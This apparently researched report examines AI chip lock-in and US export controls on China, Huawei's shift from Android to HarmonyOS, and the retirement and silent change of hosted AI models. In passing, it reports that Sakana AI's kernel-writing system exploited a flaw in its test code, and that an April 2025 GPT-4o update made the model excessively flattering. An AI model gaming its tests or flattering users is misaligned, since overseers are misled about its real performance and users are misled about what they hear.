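Developers rarely publish what a move cost them, but tests show how much speed weak software can waste. The research firm SemiAnalysis found in 2026 that DeepSeek's new V4 model ran poorly at first on AMD's ROCm. It also ran poorly on Nvidia's own inference software, and the firm's staff had to repair part of the code themselves. In December 2024 the same firm had compared AMD's MI300X with Nvidia's H100 in matrix multiplication. The AMD chip was rated at 1,307 trillion operations a second but reached about 620, while the Nvidia chip was rated at 989 and reached about 720. AMD's chip was therefore 14% slower in use, although its rating was about a third higher. AMD has since improved its software, so the test is a better guide to the effect of immature software than to how the two companies compare now.

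The cost of porting matters less to a large buyer. Suppose porting costs $20 million and the new chips cut a developer's computing bill by 10%. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on computing saves $200 million a year and recovers the cost in about five weeks. A start-up that spends $5 million a year saves $500,000 a year and would need 40 years.

Patel pressed Huang on this point, noting that five large cloud companies provide about 60% of Nvidia's revenue and that the biggest AI laboratories can afford to write their own kernels. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang replied that Anthropic is an exception, and that most of the chips in those clouds serve outside customers, who want hardware that works with everyone's software. He added that Nvidia's engineers often double the speed of a laboratory's software. His answer is persuasive about start-ups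 but much less so about large laboratories, which China's leading developers resemble.

AI systems that write kernels could lower the cost for everyone. The work suits them because a computer can check whether a kernel is correct and measure how fast it runs. Early results were mixed. *KernelBench* (Ouyang et al., 2025) gave models 250 PyTorch tasks, and the best models matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of them. *MultiKernelBench* (Wen et al., 2025) included Huawei's chips and found that models did worse on platforms that were rarer in their training data. That favours CUDA, which has far more public code to learn from. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced very large speed-ups, then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the test code.

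Google DeepMind had more success that year with AlphaEvolve, which made an important kernel for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, cutting total training time by 1%. The kernel ran on Google's own chips, so AI can help outside CUDA as well. Models have improved considerably since, so the 2025 failures are weak evidence of what a developer could do now. But Huang told Patel that Nvidia also uses a lot of AI to write kernels. Easier kernel writing therefore helps customers leave Nvidia but doesn't necessarily help its rivals catch up in speed.

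### The dispute over selling to China

Huang claims that half of the world's AI developers are in China. He argues that if they work on CUDA, the open-weight models they release will run best on Nvidia's chips wherever people download them. He fears that buyers in the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia will find that the cheapest good models run best on Chinese hardware if those developers work on Huawei's chips instead. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to a Senate committee in December, Huang (2026) stated as a principle that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology.

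Some officials have made the same case. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, but withhold the best chips. When the government eased its rules on the H200 in January 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security announcement that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

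Critics doubt that selling chips to China would keep its developers dependent on Nvidia. Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, and Chinese companies still built strong competitors. Huang answered that programmers can't change computing platforms as easily as drivers change car brands. Critics also think the computing power China would gain matters more than its developers' dependence. Rhodium Group notes that Chinese model builders have repeatedly named computing power as a core constraint, and Patel cited estimates that China can produce about a tenth as much of it as the United States. He gave the example of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds security flaws in software. Because an American company reached that level first, it could give others time to fix the flaws before such models spread.

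Senators of both parties took the critics' side at the December hearing. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Democrat Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of spending years raising profits by putting national security at risk. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips are reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut".

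For sales to work as Huang hopes, Beijing has to let Chinese companies keep buying Nvidia's chips, and those companies have to keep using CUDA even once Huawei's chips are good enough. Their continued use of CUDA also has to benefit the United States more than China's added computing power harms it. His critics have to show that Beijing would push Nvidia out whatever Washington did, and that Chinese factories cannot soon replace the missing chips. If Huawei could replace them immediately, a ban would end Nvidia's sales without hurting China much.

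Huang told Patel that China has plenty of chips and that its companies want Nvidia's because they are better. Both statements can be true, but the better Nvidia's chips are, the more selling them helps Chinese developers. If the American government banned sales, China would keep the chips it already had, so any power the government gains from sales depends on China still needing more.

### The record since 2022

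The United States first restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with versions that fell just inside the limits, which the government then tightened.

| Date | American action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence required for Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to those chips, and to Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad | Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 |
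| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Sales stopped |
| July 2025 | Government promised H20 licences | Beijing discouraged purchases |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Beijing restricted imports |
| November 2026 | Licence required to supply large data centres serving Chinese firms | Nvidia had already stopped shipping the H200 to China |

The H20 gives the clearest test. Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence. The government reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. But in the quarter to October 2025, H20 sales were only about $50 million, even though licences were available. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks and urged companies not to buy the chip. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction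 had offended Chinese leaders and contributed to this response. When a supplier's government announces a plan to create dependence, it gives the other government a reason to prevent that dependence. Fortune (2025) reported that by that October Huang was saying Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that China could buy Nvidia's H200 chip in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licences for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000. This rating multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven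 times the score of the H20, which the US had refused China in April 2025 and which scores about 2,400.

The rule also requires that an independent American laboratory test samples from each shipment, that exports not delay American orders, and that shipments of a product to China not exceed half of what American customers have received. The presumption of refusal still applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. A Chinese company could therefore seek H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, where Beijing controls imports, but could expect a refusal for one in Singapore, outside Beijing's import controls.

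Beijing was again reluctant to accept the chips. Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, already thought China was "rejecting" the H200. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

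Chinese companies evidently still wanted the chips, as Huang says, but their government would not let them buy freely. Lock-in discourages developers from switching because they would have to rewrite their code, but the government can accept that extra work across the whole industry for the sake of independence.

Chinese developers could also stay on CUDA by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Scott complained of this at the hearing, naming Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Rented chips would have suited a strategy of dependence better than sold ones, because the supplier can cut off a renter's access at once. In November 2026 the government moved to restrict this access as well. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered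 companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance, or roughly 760 H200s. Existing data centres above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

Chinese chipmakers have meanwhile taken much of the market. The research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026). Nvidia was still the largest single supplier, with 34% of the market to Huawei's 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

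AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) gives more of IDC's figures. Huawei's shipments rose 86% to 572,000. Shipments of AI chips other than graphics processors, 95% of which come from Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, rose about 80% to 1.016 million. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 while shipments of these chips rose by about 450,000, so buyers appear to have substituted them for Nvidia's.

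But the figures count chips, not computing power. Patel estimates that Huawei's 910C has between a third and a half of the H200's performance. If every chip Huawei shipped in those six months did half the work of an H200, they would together equal 286,000 H200s, less than half the stock held in Hong Kong. Huang replies that Chinese companies can use twice as many chips because they have abundant electricity, but that works only if the factories can make twice as many. Li (2026) found in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia kept its lead in the most demanding work even after domestic chips had taken more than half the market. The critics seem right that the waiting chips would add a great deal of computing power, and Beijing's refusal of them shows that it will give this up for independence.

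### UE8M0 and the launch of DeepSeek V4

Like a rival to Windows, a replacement for CUDA has to win over developers and users at the same time. DeepSeek has helped by coordinating its models with Chinese chipmakers. In August 2025 it said it had trained its V3.1 model using the number format UE8M0 FP8, which suited Chinese chips due out soon (Jiang, *DeepSeek’s ‘UE8M0 FP8’ innovation seen as boost for China’s AI self-sufficiency*). Shares in the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon rose 20% in a day, the most the exchange allows, and another 11% the next, according to Interconnected.

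The format saves memory by storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16. Eight bits cover only a narrow range, so each block of numbers shares a scale, which the chip uses to shrink them before storage and restore them afterwards. The scale has its own format, UE8M0, whose name means unsigned, with eight bits for the exponent and none for the digits, so the scale can only be a power of two.

A common 8-bit format goes up to 448, so a block of 32 numbers whose largest is 3,000 must be scaled down before it is stored. Dividing by 8 turns 3,000 into 375, which the format rounds to 384. Multiplying by 8 again gives 3,072, an error of 2.4%. The block takes 264 bits including its scale, compared with 512 in a 16-bit format. Because the scale is a power of two, the chip can apply it by changing exponents, without a full multiplication.

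Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring* explains that most Chinese chips at the time directly supported only 16-bit numbers and so lost performance on DeepSeek's models. It says a format with 8-bit scales cuts memory bandwidth overhead by 75%. That is the saving from replacing a 32-bit scale with an 8-bit one, but the scales are a small part of the data. For a block of 32 8-bit numbers sharing one scale, the total falls by about 8%, from 288 bits to 264.

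UE8M0, however, comes from a specification that the Open Compute Project, an industry group, published in 2023, and is not a Chinese standard. Nvidia's Blackwell chips support it directly, as Longport's *What is the UE8M0 FP8 that ignites domestic computing power chips?* points out. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies behind the specification, according to TechPowerUp. A shared format makes it easier to move a model in either direction. DeepSeek's contribution was to tell several Chinese chipmakers which format its next models would use, so that they could all build for it.

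DeepSeek took this coordination further with V4 in April 2026. It gave Chinese chipmakers early access to the model and withheld it from American ones, according to *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*. Eight Chinese makers, including Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads, announced support on the day of release, as Architects' Tech Alliance's *Eight Chinese AI Chips Achieve Day‑Zero DeepSeek‑V4 Compatibility* reports. The announcements were about running the model, which is easier to move to other chips than training. Huawei's, for example, covered inference, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*.

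Huang had called a DeepSeek release that came first to Huawei's chips "a horrible outcome" for the United States. Jason Hsu, in *America's AI Debate Keeps Returning to the Same Key Question*, warns that open models tuned for Huawei's chips could tie customers to a Chinese technology stack. Patel objected that an open-weight model can run on any suitable chip once someone does the work. V4's release supports Patel's view so far. Its early software on Nvidia was poor, and outsiders improved it without DeepSeek's help because they had the weights. A head start of a few weeks helps Huawei but doesn't lock customers in. Hsu's proposals include making the best open models run best on American and allied chips, which doesn't require selling chips to China.

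Eight companies supporting one model also do not amount to a common platform. A custom kernel written in Huawei's language will not run on a Cambricon chip, so a developer who leaves CUDA may become dependent on another chipmaker. FlagOS, a shared software layer from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, comes closer to a rival standard. It is meant to let developers write code once for many chips, and China Daily reports that it ran the smaller version of V4 on more than eight chip designs. If developers adopted it widely, they could move between Chinese chipmakers more easily than CUDA lets them move between Nvidia and other chipmakers.

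### American controls and China's own policy

China wanted its own chips well before 2022, so the American controls did not start its AI chip industry. It set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan of 2015 called for domestic suppliers to provide 70% of core components and materials by 2025. Huawei launched its first Ascend training chip in 2019.

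American export controls help to explain why China's AI chip industry has customers. Huang told the Associated Press, in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), that Nvidia had about 95% of the market before the controls. That is his own figure, but IDC's later numbers imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million AI chips in China even in the first half of 2025. A decade of Chinese industrial policy had produced alternatives, but most buyers did not choose them while Nvidia's chips were available. The American licence requirement of April 2025 made supply unreliable, and within months Beijing was putting pressure on buyers. The United States has loosened its limits twice since July 2025, but Nvidia has not regained its position. Beijing's policy is now the tighter limit on the chips that the United States allows Nvidia to sell.

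It is less clear how much of that policy is a reaction to the controls. Fortune (2026) writes that American pressure forced Chinese chipmakers to speed up, and repeated cut-offs gave Beijing a good argument for accepting worse chips. But the Chinese government had planned for self-sufficiency since 2014 and might have restricted Nvidia anyway once Huawei's chips were adequate. The controls probably brought that moment forward, but the available evidence is not enough to measure by how many years.

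Export controls have encouraged China to replace American chips, but they have also slowed that replacement. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that China is adapting through more efficient models, and cites DeepSeek. Yet DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough in early 2025, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, so its success is poor evidence that Chinese developers can do without American chips. Separate American and allied controls deny China the most advanced chipmaking machines, which limits how many good chips can be made for Huawei. Rhodium Group concludes that China's computing power will stay well below the American level unless the country can build a self-sufficient supply chain for AI chips.

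## Android and Huawei: open code without Google's services and updates

Any phone maker can copy Google's Android operating system free of charge, and nobody can recall the copy. In May 2019 an American order stopped Google from supplying anything that was not already public to Huawei, by then the world's second-largest phone maker. Huawei's new phones still ran Android, but they came without Google's app store, maps or email, and many apps from other companies worked badly on them. The case is an early test of how much independence a free download gives, which is also in dispute for open-weight AI models.

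### The open system and the licensed services

Android has two layers. The first is the operating system, whose source code Google publishes through the Android Open Source Project (AOSP). Anyone may use or change this code and sell phones that run it. The second, Google Mobile Services, runs on top of it and includes the Play Store, Gmail, Maps, YouTube and a background program called Google Play Services. Phone makers need a licence from Google for this second layer.

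Before a maker can apply for a Play Store license, it has to build a phone that meets Google's hardware and software requirements and passes a set of automated tests, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Compatibility program overview*. The tests are free, but Google can still refuse to license the Play Store to a maker whose phone passes them. Google cannot stop anyone from using the open code, according to the project's *Compatibility Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

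Other companies' apps depend on Google's licensed software too. A taxi app, for example, may use Google Play Services to draw its map, locate the passenger and tell them the car has arrived. On a phone without Google Play Services, the app may open but show a blank map and never deliver the message. The developer can use another supplier's service for each function, but then has to write, test and maintain a second version of the app.

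Google's contracts also discouraged phone makers from using the open code without Google's services. To license Search and the Play Store, a maker had to promise not to sell any device with a version of Android that Google had not approved, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026). A maker that tried its own version on one cheap model risked losing the Google licences for all its phones. Google argues that compatibility lets developers write one app that works on every Android phone. In July 2026 the court nevertheless upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion, partly because the condition was liable to limit the market for other versions of Android. After the European Commission's original decision in 2018, Google had already dropped the condition for phones sold in Europe.

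### How a security fix reaches a phone

Phones need security fixes for years after their owners buy them, and Google cannot send most of these fixes directly to other companies' phones. Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025) describes how the fixes usually reach users. Google confirms a flaw, writes a patch and sends it privately to phone and chip makers about 30 days before it publishes a bulletin. Each phone maker merges the patch into its own version of Android and tests it. In some countries, the phone maker also needs the mobile operator's approval before sending the update to users.

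Some fixes arrive faster because Google can send them without going through the phone's maker. It updates apps such as Gmail through the Play Store, and on phones with Android 10 or later it can also replace certain parts of the operating system. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Security Bulletin* (March 2026) lists a critical flaw in the software that decodes audio and video. An attacker could use it to run code on a phone remotely, without the owner doing anything. Google could send that fix directly to phones with its services, while owners of other phones had to wait for the maker to release it.

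Receiving patches privately before publication also lets a phone maker protect its users sooner. Suppose two makers each need 30 days to merge and test a patch. One receives it 30 days before Google publishes the bulletin, so it can update its phones on the day of publication. The other relies on public code and can't start until that day, so its phones stay vulnerable for another 30 days, while attackers can study the published patch to find the flaw.

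Google has since slowed the release of Android's public code. In 2025 it moved most fixes into quarterly bulletins, for which its partners get several months' notice, and stopped publishing the source code of the smaller monthly updates. From 2026 it publishes Android's source code only in the second and fourth quarters, according to a notice in the Android Open Source Project's *Android XR Bulletin* (2026), though Google still promised in the March security bulletin to release source patches within 48 hours. The quarterly schedule helps manufacturers that struggle to ship updates every month, but it makes companies that use only the open code wait longer than Google's partners do.

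### What the order stopped and what it left

On 16 May 2019 the American government put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, a register of organisations that cannot receive American goods, software or technology without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cited an indictment accusing Huawei of breaking sanctions on Iran, and said officials would refuse licences by default. The affiliates included Huawei's phone business and HiSilicon, its chip designer.

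Within days of the blacklisting, Google suspended its business with Huawei, except for open-source code, according to Reuters' *Google suspends some business with Huawei after Trump blacklist* (2019). Google could still share that code because American export rules do not cover technology available to the public without restrictions. Two months earlier Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, had told Reuters that nobody had a legal right to keep a company from Android's open-source licence. He was right about the code, but Huawei's customers in Europe, its second-largest market, also expected Google's apps.

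From 20 May 2019, a temporary licence softened the order by letting American companies support phone models that had been available to the public by 16 May. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) limited this support to bug fixes, security patches and other updates that added no new functions. An update could repair a fault in the camera software, for example, but not add a new camera mode. The government renewed the licence for a few weeks or months at a time, although people keep phones for years.

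| What Google supplied | Models on sale by 16 May 2019 | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Published Android code and patches | Still available | Still available |
| Play Store and Google's apps | Kept, with updates | Unavailable |
| Direct help with security patches | Allowed until 13 August 2020 | Forbidden |

Two expensive Huawei phones from the same year therefore differed in their access to Google's services. The P30 Pro, on sale before the order, kept them, while the Mate 30 Pro, released a few months later, had none, as Android Central's *From the Editor's Desk* (2020) points out. Some Mate 30 Pro owners installed Google's apps from an unofficial website until it shut down. In February 2020 Google warned that unofficial copies might contain malicious changes and would not work reliably, because it did not allow its services to run on phones it had not certified. CnTechPost's *Google warns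 users of risks of sideloading its apps on Huawei devices* (2020) reprints the statement.

The temporary licence ended in August 2020. Phone and network companies had warned the government that unpatched phones would endanger their owners and other people on the same networks. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted part of this argument. Its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) permanently allowed companies to share research on security flaws with Huawei, but let the permission to support existing phones lapse.

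Google said the licence had been key to sending official Android updates, Engadget reported at the time. Huawei promised that existing phones would see "no impact", according to Android Authority (2020). Both accounts were incomplete. Google's apps kept working on the older phones, and Huawei kept sending patches taken from public code. But Huawei's next system for them, EMUI 11, still used Android 10 when other makers were moving to Android 11. This risk fell mostly on phone owners in countries that had no part in the American decision.

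### Separating the loss of Google from the loss of chips

Estimates by the research firm IDC show where the order hurt Huawei's phone shipments. The figures are in millions and include Honor, then Huawei's cheaper brand.

| Year | China | Rest of the world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 91 | 63 | 154 |
| 2018 | 105 | 101 | 206 |
| 2019 | 141 | 100 | 241 |
| 2020 | 125 | 64 | 189 |

Huawei's foreign shipments grew by 60% in 2018, stopped growing in 2019 and fell by 36% in 2020, when the world market shrank by about 6%. The damage was delayed because Huawei could keep selling older models with Google's services. Android Central called the newer models "all but unrecommendable outside of China" in *Google warns users against sideloading its apps on Huawei devices*.

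Huawei's shipments in China rose by a third in 2019. Buyers there lost almost nothing from the order, because the government blocks most of Google's services and Chinese phones already came with other app stores and maps. The rise does not show how Chinese sales would have gone without the order, because some buyers may have chosen Huawei out of patriotism and because the company put more effort into its home market. In 2020 its shipments in China fell by 11%, about as much as the Chinese market as a whole.

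The United States next restricted Huawei's access to chips. On 15 May 2020 it barred foreign factories that used American technology from making chips to Huawei's designs without a licence, and on 17 August it extended the rule to other companies' chips if they were going to Huawei. TSMC of Taiwan, Huawei's main chip manufacturer, stopped supplying it that September. Huawei sold Honor in November, and in 2021 it shipped only about 35 million phones worldwide. Part of that fall came from no longer counting Honor's phones. But sales under Huawei's own name also collapsed in China, which the loss of Google's services cannot explain.

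Huawei had just begun to offer foreign buyers a replacement for Google's services when a chip shortage left it short of phones to sell them. As a result, nobody can tell from its later foreign sales how well the replacement would have done with a normal supply of chips.

### From Huawei Mobile Services to HarmonyOS

Huawei first replaced the licensed layer and kept the open one. Huawei Mobile Services gave apps functions for messages, maps, payments and location, and AppGallery replaced the Play Store. In September 2019, the company promised $1 billion to attract developers and users. A year later it reported 1.8 million registered developers and 96,000 apps that used Huawei Mobile Services. The taxi company could now get its map and messages from Huawei, but paying developers could not bring back YouTube or Gmail, because Google was not allowed to supply them.

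Huawei announced its HarmonyOS operating system in August 2019. It started on televisions and reached phones in June 2021. The early phone versions contained AOSP code and ran Android apps, so users could switch without losing their apps. But developers gained nothing by writing for HarmonyOS, since their Android apps already worked on it.

Huawei removed that compatibility with HarmonyOS 5, launched in October 2024. According to Xinhua's *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026), the system has its own kernel (the core program that controls the hardware) and programming language, and uses no Linux or Android code. Android apps don't run on it unless their developers rewrite them. Huawei had about 15,000 apps and services ready at launch. WeChat, the messaging and payment app that most people in China use every day, was not generally released for the system until January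 2025.

Whether rewriting an app pays off depends mostly on how many phones run the system. Suppose a rewrite costs 4 million yuan, one phone owner in twenty uses the app, and each user brings in 2 yuan a year. With 10 million phones, the app has 500,000 users and earns 1 million yuan a year, so the developer recovers the cost in four years. With 100 million phones, it takes about five months. Early rewrites are hard to get, but the largest Chinese app companies had several reasons to go first. Huawei's customers were numerous and fairly rich, its engineers helped, and local governments, including Shenzhen's, supported the work.

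On 24 November 2026 Huawei announced that more than 100 million phones, tablets and computers were running HarmonyOS 5 or later, 25 months after the launch. TechNode's *Huawei’s native HarmonyOS tops 100 million installations, third-party tracker estimates* (2026) reports that Qimiao, an outside tracker, had estimated the same total eight days earlier. Huawei also counts more than 460,000 apps and services and 12 million registered developers. That is about 26 registered developers for each app or service, so registration is weak evidence that a developer is writing software.

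Huawei has the money to develop HarmonyOS. Xinhua reports that the company spent 121.38 billion yuan (about $18.1 billion) on research and development in the first half of 2026. That sum covers chips, networks and everything else Huawei develops, so it is only an upper limit on what HarmonyOS cost in those months. But few phone makers could afford even a small part of it.

### What the home market explains

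The research firm Counterpoint estimates that HarmonyOS had 22% of Chinese smartphone sales in the third quarter of 2026, up from 17% a year earlier. Apple's iOS had 18% and Android 60%. Worldwide, HarmonyOS had 5%, against 21% for iOS and 74% for Android. Li (2026), in *鸿蒙中国市场份额超苹果iOS，软件概念股走强*, reports these figures and links the rise in China to Huawei's phone sales, which grew by 12% while the Chinese market shrank by 10%.

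These are shares of new sales, which change faster than shares of devices in use. Gizchina's *HarmonyOS Hits 100 Million, but the Next Goal Is Harder* (2026) cites an anonymous tipster's estimate that the 100 million devices make up 7.8% of China's market. That implies a total of about 1.3 billion devices, so the tipster was presumably counting those already in use.

The two Counterpoint figures also show that little of the recovery took place abroad. If China buys a little under a quarter of the world's smartphones, 22% of its sales is about 5% of the world's, so Chinese buyers would account for nearly all HarmonyOS phones sold.

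China protected Huawei from Google's services much more than from rival phones. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Apple all compete there, and HarmonyOS still has less than a quarter of sales. Huawei had a large home market where lacking Google's services was no disadvantage, and where a few hundred Chinese companies made most of the apps people needed. Microsoft had no such market for Windows Phone. It paid developers and wrote some apps for them, but too few people used the system to keep developers interested, and Microsoft gave up on it in 2017.

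Huawei needed advanced chips to recover even in its home market. Its sales in China recovered only after August 2023, when it released the Mate 60 Pro with an advanced processor made by SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. HarmonyOS 5 came out more than a year later, so the new operating system cannot have started the recovery, though it benefited from customers who were already coming back.

The cut-off did change what Huawei and Chinese app makers were willing to pay for. Huawei told Reuters in 2019 that it had spent several years on a contingency plan in case it lost Android, so the idea predated the order. But while Huawei still had Google's licence, a phone without Google's apps would have sold badly abroad, and outside Europe Huawei could have lost the licence for its other models by selling one. Once the licence was gone, Huawei risked much less by selling such a phone. Chinese state media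 now present HarmonyOS as proof that sanctions can be overcome, as in *Huawei's HarmonyOS powers more than 100m devices* (Liu and Zhang, 2026). That is fair for the Chinese market, but it leaves out that Huawei has not rebuilt its phone business abroad.

Huawei has not fully left Android either. When it introduced the new system, it said its phones and tablets outside China would stay on EMUI, which uses AOSP code and runs Android apps without Google's services, according to *Huawei will keep Android app support for international devices*. Foreign buyers of those devices still depend on how soon Google publishes its code and how quickly Huawei can adapt it.

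## Hosted software and AI models: updates, retirements and shared interfaces

Huawei's older phones kept working after Google withdrew its help because Android ran on the phones themselves. Similarly, a company that dislikes the new version of an installed accounting program can keep using the old one for years. If the supplier hosts the program on its own computers, the company cannot refuse an update, and it has nothing to run if the service stops.

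In return, the customer needs no hardware of its own and gets repairs and improvements as soon as they are ready. This suits many businesses for email or accounting, where a new version does much the same job as the last. The arrangement is riskier with AI models, because a new model can respond differently to the same request, and suppliers replace their models often. Anthropic says it has deprecated most of its models, meaning scheduled them for removal, around a year after release.

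### GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, until then the default model in ChatGPT, without advance notice. Many users protested. Some had grown attached to the old model, which had a people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers within days.

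On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave fifteen days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time, on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative writing, and that newer models now offered the warmth they had missed. It added that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure counts all ChatGPT users, it understates demand, because free users could not choose the model. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

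Users kept their old conversations, but newer models generated any further replies. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, customised versions of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4o also switched automatically to newer models, though business and university customers could keep GPT-4o in theirs until 3 April. OpenAI still offers developers two versions of GPT-4o through its API and plans to end them on 14 January 2027, eleven months after the model left ChatGPT.

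The protests won subscribers about six more months of access to the model. OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen because subscribers could cancel, but they had no right to the model and no copy of it.

### Notice periods and automatic replacement

Suppliers retire models mainly to free up chips. Suppose a model occupies chips that could serve 1,000 people at a time, but only 50 are still using it. The supplier is paying for hardware that is 95% idle, while its new model may be short of capacity. Anthropic gives capacity as its reason in *Model deprecations*, and acknowledges that retirement forces users to migrate and ends researchers' access. It has promised to preserve the weights of retired models and hopes to offer the models again one day, but until then its customers cannot run them.

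| Supplier | Stated minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised ones, as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |
| Google | Two weeks for previews | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 2 November to 1 December 2026 |

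Suppliers do not always keep to these notice periods. OpenAI allows itself shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it announced the end of the last GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions in its API only three months ahead, without giving a reason. Google gave 11 days' notice before ending Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A government order can also eliminate the notice period, as one against Anthropic's models did in June 2026. Some large customers can keep a model running after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity, which OpenAI sometimes sells.

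Google's guide to its models describes stable ones as versions that ["usually don't change"](Google) and gives no minimum notice for them.

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 with an introductory price meant to last until the end of the year. On 8 October, it announced that the model was deprecated and that requests for it would now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Argon came out on 13 October and will be replaced after nine weeks. Google gave two weeks' notice that requests for it will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

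Automatic replacement keeps a program running even if nobody updates it, but the program may behave differently or cost more to run. Argon and Carbon both cost $20 per million output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes), but Google warns that Carbon can use more tokens on hard tasks. If an answer that took Argon 10,000 tokens takes Carbon 15,000, its cost rises from 20 cents to 30 cents.

Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that rerouting calls to another model is worse than a shutdown, because a shutdown produces an obvious error on the first day. This is a fair point for a program whose answers somebody relies on, but the owner of a small website with no engineer on call may prefer a different model to none. Phone apps are the hardest case because, if the developer wrote the model's name into the app, each phone keeps requesting the old model until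 its owner installs an update.

Intermediaries can end access sooner than the developer does. The German reseller T-Systems set 30 November 2026 as the end date for Claude Fable 5 in its *Scheduled for Retirement*, while Anthropic will keep the model until at least June 2027. According to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Google Cloud planned to retire its hosted copies of 16 open models in October, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. Customers could download the same weights and run them elsewhere, which they cannot do with a retired Gemini or Claude model.

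### Changes in behaviour under the same name

A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Its accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

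The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that these results showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. Much of the code had failed only because the June version put formatting marks around it. But a business whose program fed that code straight into another system would still have had to fix the failure.

The suppliers themselves reported two later cases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that the model had become excessively flattering, and began reversing the update three days later. Its standard tests had not caught the problem. In August and September 2025 three faults in Anthropic's systems degraded some of Claude's answers, although Anthropic had not changed the model's weights. One fault sent requests to wrongly configured servers and, in the worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

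In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared answers from 31 hosted copies of Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had released, and found that 11 copies differed statistically. One possible reason is that some hosts store the weights less precisely to save memory. The test needs a reference copy, which customers of a closed model don't have, so they can only compare new answers with old ones they saved.

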